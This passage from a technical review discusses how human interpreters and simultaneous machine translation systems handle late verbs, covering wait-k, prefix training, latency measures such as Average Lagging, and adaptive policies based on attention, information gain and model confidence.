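The five anticipations that Guarini found fit these descriptions fairly well. An interpreter said the negation before the speaker in only one of them, the one from the Patent Office. Scholz had just announced "the simple truth" and continued "Viele Bürgerinnen und Bürger trauen der EU" ("many citizens trust the EU"), with the "nicht" still to come. The interpreter correctly said "Many citizens do not trust the European Union".

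In three other cases the interpreter indicated only the direction of the sentence, saying "unfortunately", "however" or "but" before or just as the speaker said "nicht". Guarini calls this pragmatic anticipation. It commits the interpreter to less than supplying a verb would. "However, this hope" can be followed by "was not fulfilled" or "soon faded", though it would sound odd before "came true".

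The remaining case comes from the interpreter who prefers the least committal word. The speaker said "das ist im wiedervereinten Deutschland nicht anders" ("it is no different in reunified Germany"). The interpreter began with "And it is" while the speaker was saying "nicht", and continued "the case for us in Germany". Guarini counts this as anticipation, but "it is" was also a literal translation of "das ist" and could still have led to "different". The wording seems closer to the interpreter's own account of waiting for more information before committing.

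Interpreters' reports about themselves are not always reliable. The two interpreters who thought the slow speech had helped them to anticipate did not anticipate in any of the slow sentences Guarini analysed. A student in her first pilot told her that it was impossible not to anticipate when working from German, but had not done so in any of the ten sentences Guarini examined. All three may have anticipated elsewhere in the speeches.

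### Keeping the sentence open

Non-committal wording lets an interpreter go on talking without choosing between the likely endings. The minister who did not agree ("nicht zugestimmt") to the Commission's proposal can serve as an example again. The renderings below are constructed:

| | Before "nicht zugestimmt" | After it | Still in memory when the verb arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | "The minister" | "did not agree to the Commission's proposal yesterday" | the proposal, whose it was, and when |
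| Neutral filler | "The minister, it has to be said," | "did not agree to the Commission's proposal yesterday" | the same |
| Reordering | "As for the Commission's proposal, the minister yesterday" | "did not agree to it" | very little |
| General verb | "The minister responded to the Commission's proposal yesterday" | "and did not agree to it" | very little |

A neutral filler only gains the interpreter time. Merkel opened the speech mentioned above by saying that it was a pleasure to speak to the Parliament, with the verb "sprechen" ("to speak") at the end of the sentence. Her interpreter first said "I am here in the European Parliament", which was true however the sentence ended. The interpreter then said "It is my great pleasure to address the chamber" at about the time Merkel reached "sprechen".

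Fillers can also come in the middle of a sentence. When Scholz spoke about protecting the Union's external borders, the words "dürfen wir die EU-Staaten" ("may we the EU countries") left it unclear whether he would allow something or forbid it. One interpreter said "it's important that we", which would have suited either, and then "don't leave the EU countries in the lurch". Guarini considers the addition harmless, since Scholz obviously thought the matter important. But "it's important that we don't" is slightly weaker than "dürfen nicht", which means "must not".

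The drawback of stalling is clearer when the wait is longer. In another sentence of his speech, Scholz says that without secure external borders, free movement within Europe, which results from the Schengen Agreement, cannot work. The German takes almost seven seconds to reach "nicht funktionieren" ("not work"). One interpreter started less than two seconds in and kept going with "we have to see that this is something that", reaching "would not be able to work" just after the speaker had finished. The listeners heard the negation promptly and correctly, but "this" had replaced free movement, and the Schengen Agreement was missing. The interpreter could have mentioned both in the time the filler took.

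Reordering avoids this because everything the interpreter says comes from the speaker. One sentence in Steinmeier's speech begins "Denn wir in Deutschland haben" ("for we in Germany have"), breaks off for an aside about what listeners will have noticed from his brief remarks, and only then ends with "beileibe nicht alle Antworten" ("by no means all the answers"). After "haben", the interpreter does not know what Germans have, or whether the sentence will be negative. The aside, however, is complete in itself, so the interpreter can translate it first. One interpreter waited five seconds, started with "you will realise from my brief remarks that we in Germany" and was then ready to add "don't have all the answers either".

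Seven of the nine interpreters changed the order in this sentence. One of the other two said "Because", fell silent for six seconds and continued "we don't have the response to all of the questions", leaving out the aside. Little was lost here, but the comparison shows how reordering can let interpreters translate when they would otherwise be waiting.

The same sentence accounts for almost half of the 15 reorderings in the slow speech. Guarini found 11 reorderings in sentences with low redundancy and 4 in the others. Without this one sentence the difference disappears, so the difference may reflect the sentence's convenient aside more than predictability. Reordering depends on the speaker supplying a phrase that can stand first in the target language, so an interpreter who has heard only "Diese Hoffnung hat sich" has nothing to move.

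With a general verb, the interpreter needs less help from the speaker but more judgement. "The minister responded to the Commission's proposal" is correct whether she agreed, refused or objected, but wrong if the German sentence ends "keine Beachtung geschenkt" ("paid no attention"). The interpreter still has to predict what kind of verb is coming, though not the exact verb. The cautious "studied" at Van Besien's railway meeting worked in the same way.

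Using a general verb is also only half of the method. The interpreter who described it to Guarini spoke of getting the sentence out and then refining it. If the interpreter never refines it because the next sentence has already begun, listeners learn that the minister responded but not how.

Interpreters also use general words when they have missed something the speaker said. Lenglet (2015), in *Norms in Face-Threatening Instances of Simultaneous Conference Interpreting*, asked 22 interpreters, students and academics at an interpreting school about an interpreter who understands the point of a speaker's anecdote but misses the name of the household appliance in it. Two thirds of the answers favoured saying "a household appliance" over a plausible guess such as "a fridge". A wrong guess would do little harm here, so the preference seems to rest partly on the principle that interpreters should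 not invent details, as well as on a calculation of risk.

### Why a hedge is different

Non-committal wording postpones a claim, whereas a hedge such as "perhaps" or "sort of" makes the claim but weakens it. Suppose an interpreter says "The minister perhaps agreed" before hearing "nicht zugestimmt" ("did not agree"). Interpreters normally speak in the first person as if they were the speaker, so even "I think" would sound like the speaker's own words. Listeners will conclude that the speaker is unsure what the minister did, when only the interpreter is. Even if the speaker had gone on to say that she agreed, the hedge would have changed the message.

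In a set of French speeches recorded at the European Parliament in 2008, the English and Dutch interpreters used significantly more hedges per thousand words than the speakers, although interpreters are short of time and might be expected to drop them. Fu and Wang (2021), in *Hedging in interpreted and spontaneous speeches*, seem to have found the opposite. They compared interpreted English from Chinese political press briefings with spontaneous English from American ones, and found significantly fewer hedges, and less variety among them, in the interpreted speech.

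The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The Parliament figures come from comparing interpretations with the original speeches. They suggest that hedges increased when French was interpreted into English or Dutch, although languages differ in how often their speakers hedge, and an interpreter who shortens a speech but keeps all its hedges will also raise the rate per thousand words. Fu and Wang compared interpreters with people speaking English for themselves, in another country and about other subjects. If Chinese officials hedge less than American ones, faithful interpreters will hedge less too. One would have to compare the interpretations with the original Chinese to find out whether the interpreters had removed or added anything.

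The circumstances may also have differed. Interpreters at press briefings often work consecutively, which means they start after the speaker has stopped and have already heard any late verb.

Neither comparison shows that hedges express the interpreter's own uncertainty. Interpreters may add them out of politeness, from habit or to fill time. In the Parliament recordings, women hedged more than men, significantly so in Dutch, even after accounting for the hedges in the speeches they were interpreting. The women also added more hedges of their own. There is no obvious reason why they would have been less certain of what the speakers meant, so this looks more like a difference in speaking style. Evidence of uncertainty would have to come from timing, for example if interpreters added hedges mostly before they heard the verb.

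Whether interpreters may change the force of a speaker's claim depends partly on professional norms. Lenglet's questionnaire described nine awkward situations and offered several possible reactions to each. Overall, 71 per cent of the reactions people chose departed from a plain rendering, but this figure means little by itself because 23 of the 32 reactions on offer (72 per cent) were departures. The results for individual situations are more informative. When a speaker gets carried away and uses a rude term, 86 per cent of the choices were for toning it down. Professionals and the other respondents were equally willing to intervene in general. However, all of them were connected with the same school, and they were describing what they considered appropriate, which may not be what they do in the booth.

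In another situation, the speaker says "billion" but means "million". Nobody chose to repeat "billion" without comment. The other options were to correct the figure or to repeat it and add "says the speaker". That phrase lets interpreters distance themselves from a statement without making the speaker sound unsure of it.

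## Wait-k: translating a fixed number of words behind

Guarini's interpreters decided case by case whether to wait, and their habits depended partly on their usual audience. Wait-k, the best-known rule for translation machines, keeps the system k words behind the speaker regardless of the audience or the sentence. Mingbo Ma, Liang Huang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu introduced the rule in *STACL*, which they posted in 2018 and revised for publication in 2019.

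By 2022, wait-k was the most popular policy for translating speech, according to *Does Simultaneous Speech Translation need Simultaneous Models?* (Papi, Gaido and colleagues, 2022). Researchers now use it largely as a baseline. *SnakeTranslate* (2026), for example, runs current language models at k = 3, 6 and 9 for comparison with newer methods. A few recent systems still rely on it. *Simultaneous Translation between Sign Languages* (2026) applies it to signing, counting units of 160 milliseconds instead of words. *Streaming Speech-to-Text Translation with a SpeechLLM* (2026) reports that language models translating directly from live speech also use it, but calls the effects of such a fixed rule undesirable in practice.

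### Two words behind

If g(t) is again the number of source words read by target word t, and |x| is the length of the source sentence, wait-k sets

$$g(t) = \min(k + t - 1,\ |x|)$$

The minimum is there because the system cannot read past the end of the sentence. Once it has read the last source word, it writes the rest of the translation.

The main example in *STACL* is a Chinese sentence that reads, word for word, "Bush president in Moscow with Putin meet". The verb comes last, as in the German examples. With k = 2, the system reads two words before it writes anything:

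| Step | Latest Chinese word read | English word written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | zǒngtǒng (president) | pres. |
| 2 | zài (in) | bush |
| 3 | Mòsīkē (Moscow) | met |
| 4 | yǔ (with) | with |
| 5 | Pǔjīng (Putin) | putin |
| 6 | huìwù (meet) | in |
| 7 | none left | moscow |

The system writes "met" after reading only "Bush president in Moscow", three words before the Chinese verb. This is a fairly bold case of anticipation, because a president in Moscow might equally have given a speech or fallen ill, and the system has not yet read Putin's name.

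A system that never guessed would have needed a longer delay. If target word t depends on source word s, the system has read s in time only if k + t − 1 is at least s, which means

$$k \ge s - t + 1$$

Here the verb is the seventh Chinese word and the third English one, so k would have to be at least 5.

### Training on unfinished sentences

The schedule determines when the system writes, but the ability to come up with "met" comes from training. A translation model learns from pairs of sentences, each consisting of an original and a human translation. Normally it has the whole original available when it learns to produce each word of the translation. Ma and colleagues restricted it to the words it would have read by that point under the schedule. They call this prefix-to-prefix training, and its objective is to make the following quantity as small as possible:

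$$\ell_g(D) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^*) \in D}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} \log p\big(y^*_t \mid x_{\le g(t)},\, y^*_{<t}\big)$$

D is the collection of sentence pairs, and y* is the human translation. Each term is the model's probability for the translator's next word, given the source words read so far and the translator's earlier words. The system multiplies these same probabilities when it translates. The total is large when the model gives a low probability to the words the translator used. Replacing the prefix with the whole sentence x gives ordinary training.

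At k = 2, the model had to predict the third English word from the first four Chinese words. The Chinese-English training data contained many pairs in which the Chinese began "X zài Y" ("X in Y") and the English began "X met". Since the model had not yet received the Chinese verb, it could predict the English accurately only by giving "met" a high probability when the earlier words made it likely. It learned to anticipate through this training, without a separate component for prediction.

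In what Ma and colleagues call test-time wait-k, a model trained on full sentences runs on the same schedule. The verb was always available during training, so the model never had to learn what to write without one. With the Bush sentence, it went straight on to Moscow without writing a verb, translated "yǔ" ("with" or "and") as "and", and ended in nonsense.

Ma and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on 616 Chinese sentences they had set aside for development. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with human reference translations.

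| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on prefixes, same k | 34.1 | 36.7 | 37.8 | 40.0 | 41.0 | 43.2 |
| Trained on full sentences | 21.8 | 30.2 | 36.0 | 38.9 | 39.9 | 43.2 |

Prefix training adds more than 12 points at k = 1 but only about one point at k = 9, when the system has usually read what it needs. The best value of k for training was often a little higher than the one used for translating. When translating at k = 5, for instance, a model trained at k = 7 scored 39.4, against 37.8 for the model trained at k = 5. Training for a very short delay hurt translation even at longer delays, and the model trained at k = 1 scored only 15.4 when it could read the whole sentence first.

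BLEU is a poor measure of the errors that matter most here. Writing "agreed" for "refused" changes one word, so it lowers the score about as much as a clumsy choice of adjective.

Later work on speech weakened the case for prefix training. Papi and colleagues translated English speech into German and Spanish, and found that a model trained on complete recordings and run with wait-k did at least as well as models trained on partial input. They also didn't have to train a separate model for each delay.

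The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. English puts its verbs early, so a system translating from English into German seldom has to guess one. The speech systems also had average delays of about 1.7 seconds or more, and the advantage of prefix training shrank with longer delays in the Chinese experiment too. The speech results therefore do not show that a model trained on full sentences could cope with a late verb when it is only two words behind.

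### How often the guesses were right

Bilingual speakers checked 100 translated sentences in each of four directions for *STACL*, looking for words the system had anticipated and judging whether they were correct. These are the results for German into English:

| | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with an anticipated word | 44% | 27% | 8% |
| Anticipated words, as a share of all words | 4.5% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
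| Anticipated words that were correct | 26% | 56% | 60% |

Waiting for two more words cut the number of guesses by two thirds and more than doubled their accuracy, so wrong guesses fell from about 3.3 to 0.7 per cent of the output. The difference between k = 5 and k = 7 means little, because 0.6 per cent of the output for 100 sentences is probably no more than a couple of dozen words.

How often the system has to guess depends heavily on the language pair. From English into German, it anticipated 1.4 per cent of words at k = 3 and almost none at longer delays. English into Chinese was the hardest direction. The system anticipated 5.8 per cent of words at k = 3, and fewer than one in five of those guesses were correct.

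At k = 3, the German-English system was wrong far more often than Jörg's interpreters, but the interpreters could stay silent when they were unsure. A wait-3 system has to write a word at every step, even when it has no evidence for which word to choose.

Some guesses worked well. In a German sentence meaning that people in Congress cannot agree on a course of action, "einigen kann" ("can agree") comes at the end of the clause. The system wrote "agreed" three words before "einigen", probably helped by the reflexive pronoun "sich", which goes with this verb. "Nicht" ("not") had already appeared, so the system did not risk reversing the meaning. But it got the auxiliary wrong, writing that Congress "has not agreed" instead of "cannot agree".

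One example is a Chinese news sentence that could plausibly have ended in two ways. Word for word, it reads "US authorities to Saudi reporter missing a case feel concerned". The wait-3 system translated it as "the us authorities are very concerned about the saudi reporter 's missing case". The system wrote "concerned" after reading eight of the ten Chinese words, before it had read the last two, "feel" and "concerned". The guess was right, and Ma and colleagues suggest that the word "missing" prompted it.

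They then changed the last Chinese word to "bùmǎn", which means "dissatisfied". The wait-3 translation stayed the same, so it was now wrong. At least the word "concerned" was bound to stay the same, because the system commits to it after reading eight words and the two sentences are identical for the first nine. A model that always writes the most likely word will write the same one for both sentences. More training data or a better model could change which sentence is mistranslated, or perhaps lead to a vaguer word that suits both, but it could not give the right word for each.

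The system read "bùmǎn" before it had finished the English sentence, but it could not replace "concerned" because wait-k has no action for correcting a word. A reader cannot tell that "concerned" was a guess, and the "very" in front of it, which has no equivalent in the Chinese, makes the mistake sound even more certain.

The wait-5 system translated the changed sentence correctly, with "the us authorities have expressed dissatisfaction". The critical word comes tenth in the Chinese sentence and sixth in the English one, so 5 is the smallest k that avoids a guess. The words before it, "have expressed", would have fit either ending, much like an interpreter's non-committal wording. But the system wrote them because it picks the most likely word at each step, not to avoid committing to an ending.

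### Earlier systems that predicted the verb outright

Before wait-k, some researchers treated prediction as a separate step. In 2014, Grissom and colleagues built a German-English system that could guess the final verb, add it to the end of the words read so far and translate the result as if the sentence were complete. It chose the verb v that made this product largest:

$$p(v)\ \prod_{i=1}^{t} p\big(x_i \mid v,\, x_{i-n+1:i-1}\big)$$

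The first factor is how often the verb ends a sentence. The others measure how likely each word read so far is in a sentence with that verb, given the few words before it. The system considered only the 100 most common final verbs.

After each German word, the system could wait, translate what it had, guess the next word or guess the verb. It learned which to choose by imitating the best possible sequences of actions, which the researchers could work out because they had the complete training sentences. The scoring gave credit for a good partial translation at every point in the sentence, so a correct guess earned more if it came early.

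The system could not take back a mistake either. In one illustration, the German means "It was renovated yesterday", but the system outputs "he" too early and guesses the wrong verb, producing "He was designed yesterday". A less harmful error occurred in a sentence about Angela Merkel, then environment minister, who had presented ("vorgestellt") a draft programme. The system guessed "gezeigt" ("shown"), which is less exact but still makes sense, like "studied" for "approved" at the railway meeting.

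The learned policy did better than either waiting for the end of the sentence or translating word by word. But every test sentence ended in one of the 100 verbs, and an idealised translation component supplied the correct English whenever it received the correct German. The experiment therefore tested decisions about when to trust a guess, and left out much of what makes translation difficult.

The 2014 method was poor at guessing verbs. Grissom, Orita and Boyd-Graber (2016), in *Incremental Prediction of Sentence-final Verbs*, found that it tended to pick the most common verbs, so it often decided little more than whether the verb was a common one. They trained a better classifier to choose among 50 verbs. Given everything before the verb, it was right 39.9 per cent of the time in German and 29.9 per cent in Japanese. Always choosing the most frequent verb would have been right 3.7 per cent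 of the time in German and 6.05 per cent in Japanese.

They also asked Japanese speakers to choose the right ending for 200 sentences from four options. The participants got 81.1 per cent right when only the final verb phrase was missing, and 54.2 per cent when the sentence broke off at a random point. These figures are not comparable with the 50-verb results, but the classifier did clearly worse than the people on the same four-option questions. Both were more accurate when more of the sentence was available. This is a problem for simultaneous translation, because the earliest guesses save the most time but are the least reliable.

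Wait-k skips the separate guess and predicts the target word directly. This makes the system much simpler, but it loses the 2014 system's useful ability to wait depending on its prediction. A wait-k system must write at the scheduled step.

### Measuring the delay

Researchers need a measure of delay that also works for systems without a fixed k. Ma and colleagues proposed Average Lagging, which compares a system with an imaginary translator who starts at the same moment as the speaker and keeps perfect pace:

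$$AL = \frac{1}{\tau} \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \left( g(t) - \frac{t-1}{r} \right)$$

Here r is the target length divided by the source length, and τ is the first step at which the system has read the whole source. The result is an average delay, measured in source words.

The sentence about the minister who did not agree to the Commission's proposal has ten words in German and ten in English, so r is 1. At k = 3, the calculation looks like this:

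| Target word t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source words read, g(t) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Perfect pace, t − 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Lag | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The system has read everything by the eighth step, so τ is 8 and the average is 24/8 = 3, the same as k. The average excludes the last two words because the system can write them at once when the source ends. Including them would lower the average to 2.7 and make the system seem to be catching up.

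The system that never guesses has read 1, 2, 9, 9 and 10 German words by the time it writes its first five English words. Its lags are 1, 1, 7, 6 and 6, which average 4.2. By this measure, it is only 1.2 words slower than wait-3, which has to write "did not agree" before reading either "nicht" or the verb. The average also doesn't show the long silence after "minister", which a listener would notice.

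Average Lagging also ignores the time a listener needs to hear each word. Cherry and Foster (2019), in *Thinking Slow about Latency Evaluation for Simultaneous Machine Translation*, give the example of a wait-4 system translating five words into five words, with an Average Lagging of 4. If the system writes four words before reading the fifth source word, the score falls to 2.2, though the listener gains little. Their Differentiable Average Lagging allows time for each word the system writes, and gives both versions a score of 4.

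The length of the translation can also distort Average Lagging. *SimulEval* (2020), which adapted the measure to speech, found that a system could get a negative delay by stopping too early, so it calculated the perfect pace from the length of a human reference translation. But this made systems that wrote too much seem faster than they were. In an example from *Over-Generation Cannot Be Rewarded* (Papi, Gaido and colleagues, 2022), a system wrote "En primer lugar" ("in the first place") where the reference had "Primero" ("first"). Average Lagging was 198 milliseconds, although the true delay was 846. The paper's correction, Length-Adaptive Average Lagging, uses the length of the longer translation and gives 707.

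Polák, Papi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Late Than Never*, checked how well such measures agree with the actual time between a source word and its translation. Average Lagging correctly identified the faster of two speech translation systems in only 64 per cent of comparisons. The errors came mainly from systems that translated a few words promptly and left most of the sentence until the recording had ended. Without these systems, Average Lagging was right 96 per cent of the time. A new version called YAAL, which counts only words written before the recording ends, reached 98 per cent with all the systems included. Small differences in reported delay, especially in older papers, therefore deserve some caution.

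### Why no single k suits every sentence

In the minister's sentence, "nicht" is the ninth German word and "did" is the third English word, so a wait-k system needs k = 7 to avoid guessing. A ten-word relative clause after "Kommission" would raise k to 17. At 156 words a minute, 17 words take about six and a half seconds, and the system would wait that long at the start of every sentence, even an easy one. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026) also objects that a small k forces the system to invent the German verb and a large k makes it too slow.

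Time phrases can also cause difficulty. An English sentence in *STACL* describes the largest fire in the medical and health system "since the founding of new china". This phrase comes at the end of the English sentence but belongs near the beginning in Chinese. The wait-3 system needed a time expression before it had reached the phrase and wrote the Chinese for "in recent years", which makes the fire sound far less exceptional. By the formula above, k would have to be about 17 for this 23-word sentence. Ma and colleagues accept that no wait-k system would work here and that a good policy would wait until the end.

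They did solve a different problem, which is that a fixed schedule can drift. English translations from Chinese have about 1.25 words for every Chinese word. A wait-3 system that writes one word for each word it reads therefore falls further and further behind. With a 20-word Chinese sentence, it still has eight English words to write when the source ends, and they appear all at once. The catch-up variant writes an extra word at regular intervals:

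$$g(t) = \min\big(k + t - 1 - \lfloor ct \rfloor,\ |x|\big), \qquad c = r - 1$$

The brackets around ct mean rounding down. For Chinese into English, c is 0.25, so the system writes five words for every four it reads, and only three words remain at the end of the same sentence. For English into Chinese, c is negative and the system reads extra words instead. Catch-up keeps the delay steady, but the extra words come at fixed points, regardless of when the meaning becomes clear.

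With speech, the system also has to work out how many words it has heard. The simplest method assumes that every word takes the same time. Papi and colleagues point out that a pause then counts as speech, so the system has to write something even though the speaker has said nothing new. Counting the words in the audio avoids this, and it gave better results overall in their strongest models.

Fixed schedules can also do badly when there is no reordering, as in transcription. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (Iranzo-Sánchez, Mas-Mollà and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, entered in an annual speech translation contest, that transcribes speech and then translates the transcript. In informal tests of the transcription stage, wait-k made more errors for a given delay than rules that respond to the model's output, particularly at short delays.

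According to *Attention-Based Adaptive Policies for Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation* (2026), the main limitation of fixed policies is that they cannot determine whether the system has enough context to translate accurately. Yet a wait-k model already calculates a probability for every word it might write next. After reading eight Chinese words, the model had a probability for "concerned", but the schedule required it to write a word at that step however low that probability was.

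## Policies that decide when enough has been heard

An adaptive policy uses such probabilities, or other information from inside the model. Each time new speech arrives, the system works out which word it would write next and scores how safe that word is. If the score is on the right side of a threshold, the system WRITEs the word and considers the next one. Otherwise it READs more speech and tries again. Moving the threshold trades speed against accuracy, much as changing k does in wait-k.

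Policies differ mainly in how they calculate the score used to decide whether the system has heard enough. The score has to be based on the speech so far, so it can only be an indirect sign.

### Attention to the newest audio

Many translation models use a mechanism called cross-attention. For each word the model produces, cross-attention gives every short slice of the audio a weight, and slices with larger weights influence the word more. If much of the weight falls on the last fraction of a second, the word probably depends on something the speaker is still saying.

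*Attention-Based Adaptive Policies for Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation* turns this into a simple rule. Audio arrives in pieces of 320 milliseconds, which the model divides into eight slices. The system generates a candidate word y, then runs the model again to find the weights for that word. If n is the number of slices so far and λ<sub>i</sub> is the weight of slice i, the system writes the word only when

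$$\sum_{i=n-7}^{n} \lambda_i(y) < \alpha$$

In one illustration, the threshold α is 0.2. The newest slices have a combined weight of 0.55 for one candidate word, so the system reads on. For another candidate, their combined weight is 0.15, so the system writes the word.

The table gives the best BLEU score that this rule and wait-k reached at different average delays, translating into English:

| Average delay | French: attention | French: wait-k | German: attention | German: wait-k |
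|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 s | 26.1 | 22.0 | 14.0 | 13.3 |
| 1–1.5 s | 27.7 | 24.5 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| 1.5–2 s | 28.3 | 27.2 | 15.6 | 16.6 |
| 2–2.5 s | – | 28.4 | 17.2 | 17.7 |
| 2.5–3 s | 28.5 | 28.6 | 18.0 | 18.0 |

The attention rule is clearly better than wait-k for French at short delays. For German, wait-k matches it at a delay of about one second and does better at longer delays. This is surprising, because a fixed delay ought to do worst in a language with late verbs. The model was small and translated German poorly at every delay, so the result may be weak evidence about attention in general.

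But the rule may have trouble with late verbs, because the weights show which parts of the audio influenced a word, not whether they were enough to settle it. In the German sentence about the minister, a model could guess "agreed" a second or two after the speaker said "Vorschlag" ("proposal"), before the speaker reached "nicht zugestimmt" ("did not agree"). Because the guess came from "Vorschlag", the newest audio would have little weight, and the rule would let the guess through.

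Many models already have attention weights, so a policy can use them without retraining the model. *SimulU* (Djanibekov, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule to turn an ordinary speech translation model into a simultaneous one for whole TED talks. The system drafts a translation of the recent audio and speaks only the words before the first one that depends mostly on the newest slices. In six of eight languages, its translation quality was higher than that of systems that chain separate components together, and it usually started speaking within one to two seconds. That delay covers only the first word of a talk, and the talks last about eleven minutes on average, so it doesn't show how far behind the system was later.

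### What more audio would add

Waiting is worthwhile only if more speech would make the next word clearer. Liu, Hirschkind and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Entropy Information Adaptation with Temporal-Awareness Networks for Simultaneous Speech Translation*, build their policy on this idea. In training they have the whole recording, so they can compare the probability of the correct next word with and without the rest of the audio:

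$$F(t,n) = \log P(s_{n+1} \mid a_T, S_n) - \log P(s_{n+1} \mid a_t, S_n)$$

Here a<sub>t</sub> is the audio up to time t, a<sub>T</sub> is the whole recording, S<sub>n</sub> is the translation so far, and s<sub>n+1</sub> is its next word. The difference F is the information gain.

Suppose the system has received "Die Ministerin" and output "The". It gives "minister" a probability of 0.90, and would give it 0.95 with the whole sentence. The gain is log(0.95/0.90), or about 0.05, so the system should output the word without waiting. If the next word, "did", has a probability of 0.10 now and would have 0.90 with the whole sentence, the gain is log 9, or about 2.2, and the system should wait for more input.

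A live system cannot calculate F because it does not have the rest of the recording. Liu and colleagues therefore train a small extra network to estimate the gain using only the audio so far, and the system keeps reading while the estimate is above a threshold. They train the network only to give higher estimates where the gain is higher, which worked better than training it to reproduce the exact values. As a result, the estimate is not a probability, and only testing can show which threshold works well.

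The original version of this policy sometimes got stuck in what Liu and colleagues call a read loop. The estimate stayed at about the same level as more audio came in, so the system kept reading until the recording ended. They suspected that the network lacked information about how much time had passed, so they added a clock that counts the seconds of audio heard. Read loops became rarer, and with German recordings and an average delay of about 1.8 seconds, BLEU rose from 29.7 to 33.0, compared with 33.4 when the same translation model has the whole recording.

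The clock makes the system a little like wait-k, since it becomes more likely to write as time passes, whether or not the verb has arrived. This evidently helps with short recordings of single sentences, but it could make the system write too soon when a long relative clause comes before the verb.

### Writing while the model is confident

The most direct signal is the probability the model gives to its own next word. Hoang and Axelrod (2026), in *Learning When to Commit from Partial Speech for End-to-End Simultaneous Speech Translation*, use a general speech and language model that takes in audio in two-second blocks. After each block, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and to stopping. The system subtracts one from the other:

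$$\rho = p_{\text{next}} - p_{\text{stop}}$$

Here p<sub>next</sub> is the probability of the most likely next token. If ρ is at least the threshold τ, the system writes this token, which it can't change later, and repeats the calculation for the following token. Otherwise, it waits for the next block. For example, if the most likely token has a probability of 0.6 and stopping has a probability of 0.3, ρ is 0.3, so the system writes the token at τ = 0 and waits at τ = 0.5.

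Because this model had learned from complete recordings, Hoang and Axelrod had to teach it to stop partway through a sentence. They trained it on its own translations. The model translated each whole recording, and also the first two seconds, the first four seconds and so on. For each partial recording, the training target was the part of its translation that matched the beginning of the full translation.

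An English speaker might say "The minister did not agree to the Commission's proposal". After "The minister did not", the German draft might be "Die Ministerin hat nicht", but the full translation is "Die Ministerin hat dem Vorschlag der Kommission nicht zugestimmt". Both begin with "Die Ministerin hat" and then differ, so the model learns to write those three words and stop.

Hoang and Axelrod compared the confidence rule with wait-k, counted in blocks, and with a rule that always holds back the last few words of a draft. They measured quality with COMET, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation. For each delay in a range, they took the best score a method could reach without exceeding that delay, and then averaged these scores to get the area under the quality-latency curve. The results for English into German are:

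| | Wait-k | Holding back the last words | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.7 | 48.7 | 48.6 |
| After training | 57.2 | 59.0 | 66.4 |

The confidence rule was no better than a fixed schedule before training, but well ahead afterwards. It also led for Japanese (78.4 against 68.8 for wait-k) and, by less, for Chinese (45.0 against 41.3). Part of the advantage comes from the range of delays it can cover, because a method that cannot reach a short delay gets the lowest score in the comparison for that part of the range.

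These figures are for a multi-turn format, in which blocks of audio alternate with pieces of translation, as in a conversation. Hoang and Axelrod also tried a single-turn format, in which all the audio so far comes first and the translation follows. In that format, after training, the confidence policy scored 57.0 for German and wait-k scored 56.0.

### When the confidence is misplaced

A confidence rule depends on calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Suppose a system with a confidence threshold of 0.5 has heard "Die Ministerin hat dem Vorschlag der Kommission gestern" and written "The minister". Suppose also that "agreed" is the right next word in 55 of 100 sentences like this one.

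| | Probability of "agreed" | Probability of stopping | Difference | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated system | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | waits |
| Overconfident system | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | writes "agreed" |

Both systems have heard the same words and have the same top guess. The overconfident one speaks too soon and is wrong in 45 of the 100 sentences, including those where the next word is "nicht".

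Raising the threshold to 0.75 would stop it here, and would fully solve the problem if the system were equally overconfident everywhere. But if it is overconfident early in a sentence and about right later, a threshold high enough for the beginning will make it needlessly slow afterwards.

Hoang and Axelrod measured this with expected calibration error, which groups decisions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct decisions. In the multi-turn format, training cut the error by 63–68 per cent overall and by 68–80 per cent early in the recording. In the single-turn format, the error fell by only 3–11 per cent overall and rose slightly early in the recording. This fits the weaker single-turn results, but the two formats also used different training examples, so calibration may not fully explain the difference.

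Hoang and Axelrod judged each decision against the original model's translation of the whole recording, so if the model mistranslates a sentence the same way at every stage, committing to the mistake counts as a good decision.

They also tried to make the system commit to words earlier. During training, the next word of the full translation could replace the model's most probable word if the gap between their probabilities was within a set margin. Suppose that, on the audio so far, the model gives its most probable word 0.5 and the word from the full translation 0.2. The gap is 0.3, so with a margin of 0.2 the target stops there. With a margin of 0.5, the word goes into the target although the audio hardly supports it.

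The larger margin increased the average length of the German targets for audiobook recordings from 10.2 to 18.9 words. It also led to more severe errors, with some translations including repetition or things the speaker had not said. The smaller margin did less harm and sometimes helped with short recordings, where it allowed shorter delays.

Even a well-calibrated model can make the system wait unnecessarily when synonyms split the probability. If the model gives "approved" 0.40, "accepted" 0.35 and stopping 0.25, the system may wait because "approved" is only 0.15 above stopping, although either word would do. The opposite risk, that a late word reverses the meaning, hardly arises in these experiments because all the speech was English, which puts "not" and the verb early, and was read aloud.

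### Rewarding good timing

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different translations and timings during training, and a reward strengthens the behaviour that led to the best ones. The designer chooses what to reward, and the system learns from those rewards when to write.

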